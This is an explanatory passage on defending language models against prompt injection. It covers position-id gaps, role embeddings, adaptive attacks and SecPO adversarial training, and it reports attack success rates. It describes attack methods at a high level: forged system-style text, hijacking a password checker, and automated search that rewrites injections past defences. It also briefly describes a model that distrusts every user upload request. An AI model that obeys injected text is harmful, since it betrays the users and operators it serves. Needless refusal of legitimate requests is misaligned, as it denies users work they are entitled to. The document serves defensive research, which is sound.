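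Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed much of this problem. The model resisted 72% of attempts to hijack the password checker, up from 33%. But a second shortcut then appeared. The model became much easier to attack when a few harmless general sentences, beginning with "You are an AI assistant", came before the password instruction in the system message. The same kind of sentences did far less harm when they came after the instruction.

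The researchers tested this with an attack that tries to make the model begin its reply with a chosen word. The model resisted every time without the extra sentences, but less than 50% of the time when they were added before the instruction. To check whether the meaning of the sentences had distracted the model, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead, and then changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. Both had the same effect, which grew as the instruction moved further from the start of the prompt. The model had learned to give authority to text near the beginning. Ye and colleagues later found much the same with their role probes, which classified early text as system text whatever its tags.

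Wang and colleagues argue that developers who patch each shortcut with more data will keep finding new ones, because the format gives the model only weak evidence of role. In a Llama 3 prompt, only their order and the markers between them always distinguish system text from user text. Any other difference is a coincidence of the training set, but is often easier for the model to learn.

### Marking every token with its source

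One solution is to make the source visible at every token, in a form that text can't imitate. Transformers receive a position id with each token, normally 0, 1, 2 and so on. Wang and colleagues left a gap in this numbering between the system message and the user's message. If the system section ends at position $k$, the token at place $i$ gets the position

$$p(i)=\begin{cases}i & \text{if } i\le k\\ i+d & \text{if } i>k\end{cases}$$

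with $d$ set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same. The operator's software assigns the numbers according to where a message came from. A user can type a perfect imitation of a system turn, and every token of it will still land on the far side of the gap.

This requires fine-tuning because the model has to learn what the gap means. The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted. The first three kinds of attack try to extract the system prompt, and the last tries to make the model grant access. The third column shows the results when the researchers also trained the embeddings of the markers that surround role names.

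| Attacks | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With trained markers | With position gap | With swapped examples, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

Training the markers' embeddings achieved almost nothing, which is discouraging for attempts to solve the problem with better format tokens. The position gap helped more, but much less than the swapped examples did. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the gap raised resistance to hijacking from 37% to 50%.

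The gap helped more against the second shortcut. Among models trained with the swapped examples, those with a gap resisted attacks more often than those without one when general sentences came first. They also checked passwords about as accurately as ordinarily fine-tuned models (96% to 97%, compared with 98%).

Users can't forge the cue, but the model can still fail to use it. With the gap alone, 63% of hijacking attempts succeeded, so Wang and colleagues' title for the results section, which refers to "robust role separation", is too strong. The experiment also had only two messages, whereas an agent's prompt may alternate between trusted and untrusted text dozens of times, which a single gap can't represent.

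#### Changing the embeddings

Instructional segment embeddings, which Wu and others proposed in 2024, put the source into the vector itself. The model learns one extra vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. If $E(t)$ is the usual embedding of token $t$ and $s_r$ the vector for role $r$, the model receives

$$v=E(t)+s_r$$

ASIDE, a method from 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount and leaves those of instructions alone:

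$$v=\begin{cases}E(t) & \text{in an instruction}\\ R\,E(t) & \text{in data}\end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the rotation. A word in a web page then enters the model as a different vector from the same word in a user's request. Kariyappa and Suh instead reinforce the source signal in the model's intermediate layers.

These methods handle alternating messages better than a position gap, since every token has its own label. An ordinary token used as a substitute for a turn marker would still carry the label of untrusted data. Adding these labels to a finished model requires further training, because its weights have never processed the label vectors. The serving software must also track who supplied each token, which many programs don't do.

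Wang and colleagues report that segment embeddings did well in standard tests against attacks, and suggest using their own experiment to check how far the method separates roles. Even if the input label cannot be forged, style could still override it in later layers. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed tags in role readings from the early layers onward, but none of the models they probed used source embeddings.

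### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write better ones.

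An attacking model was trained with reinforcement learning to make StruQ's reply begin with a chosen phrase. It succeeded in every case tested, mostly by writing text that sounded like a system message. Role confusion would predict this result. StruQ had been trained to ignore simulated injections, but it still followed instructions written in a convincing system style.

Meta-SecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. A search in which another language model rewrote the injections raised that rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on HarmBench.

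The two rates for Meta-SecAlign apply to different kinds of attacker. An attacker who copies a known injection from the internet will usually fail, but one who can query the defended agent repeatedly, see its responses and use a lot of computation will usually find something that works. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't set a tight limit on computation, as is normal in security research. Many real attackers can't watch their victim's agent, but they can practise on their own copy if the model is public. Chen and colleagues accept the result and say that Meta-SecAlign doesn't solve prompt injection.

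#### Training against a live attacker

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when trained on new attacks generated against them as they learned. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), from the group behind Meta-SecAlign, reports doing this for prompt injection. During training, an attacking model proposed up to 240 injections for each example, and the defended model trained on the strongest.

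They also changed the loss. DPO measures progress against the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, which is exactly the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. SecPO measures it against the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-g_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

An ideal model would respond to an input containing an injection as though the injection weren't there. Developers can easily obtain these ideal responses for training examples, because they added the injections themselves and can remove them.

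In this example with invented numbers, $g$ is again the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad one. Suppose the undefended model has $g=-20$ with the injection and $g=60$ without it, and training has so far brought the new model to $g=20$ with the injection. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(20+20)=4$ for DPO and $0.1\times(20-60)=-4$ for SecPO. The losses are about 0.02 and 4.02. DPO has little left to gain from this example, while SecPO's gradient points in the same direction and is about 55 times as large. SecPO therefore concentrates on the examples where the injection had the most effect on the undefended model.

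The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B under the two training methods.

| Test | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with live attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, search attack, 800 attempts per task | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| worst result from three adaptive attacks | 94.0 | 13.3 |

Generating attacks during training cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack. The new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks covering tool use, following instructions, science and maths.

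This is a large improvement over earlier retraining, and the main test was demanding. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, also co-wrote *SecPO*. But the defence's developers ran these tests themselves, and they trained it on attacks from the same broad family of search methods as the main test. An attacker with 800 attempts still succeeded on about one task in eleven. Independent attackers, especially people, may do better. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, human participants beat every defence they faced, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases.

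### Recognising attacks or perceiving sources

Even a very low success rate for adaptive attacks can't show what a model has learned. The model may recognise text from a tool as data, which Ye and colleagues call role perception, or it may have become good at spotting suspicious instructions, which they call attack memorisation. To tell these apart, a tester can give the model the same instruction from a trusted and an untrusted source. A model that perceives the source will follow the instruction only when it comes from the trusted one.

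Few of these defences have faced such a test. The GPT-3.5 model trained on the instruction hierarchy did badly when Wang and colleagues moved the override between speakers. They also deliberately tested their own models, and swapping the messages exposed the first shortcut. SecAlign failed an unplanned version of the test when it ignored real users whose requests came last.

The closest evidence for Meta-SecAlign is a test in which the model had to rewrite commands without carrying them out. It produced a correct paraphrase 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. So it can treat a command as data, which would be hard for a model that only avoided commands. But the task told the model what to do with the sentence, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on the sentence's source. The main results for SecPO measure resistance to attacks and ordinary ability,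 so they also leave open whether the model relies on the source.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences work by memorisation. Their evidence supports this for the models they probed, but they didn't probe StruQ, Meta-SecAlign or any model with source embeddings. They propose using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds more patterns for it to recognise.

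Whether retraining teaches a model to tell roles apart affects its usefulness as well as its security. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that protects files by treating every upload request as suspicious. If it can't tell who is asking, it has to treat its own user's requests with the same suspicion, so the model, rather than the user, decides what to upload. Similarly, a model that learns to distrust forged reasoning by its style, without knowing where the text came from, will also have to distrust its own real reasoning.
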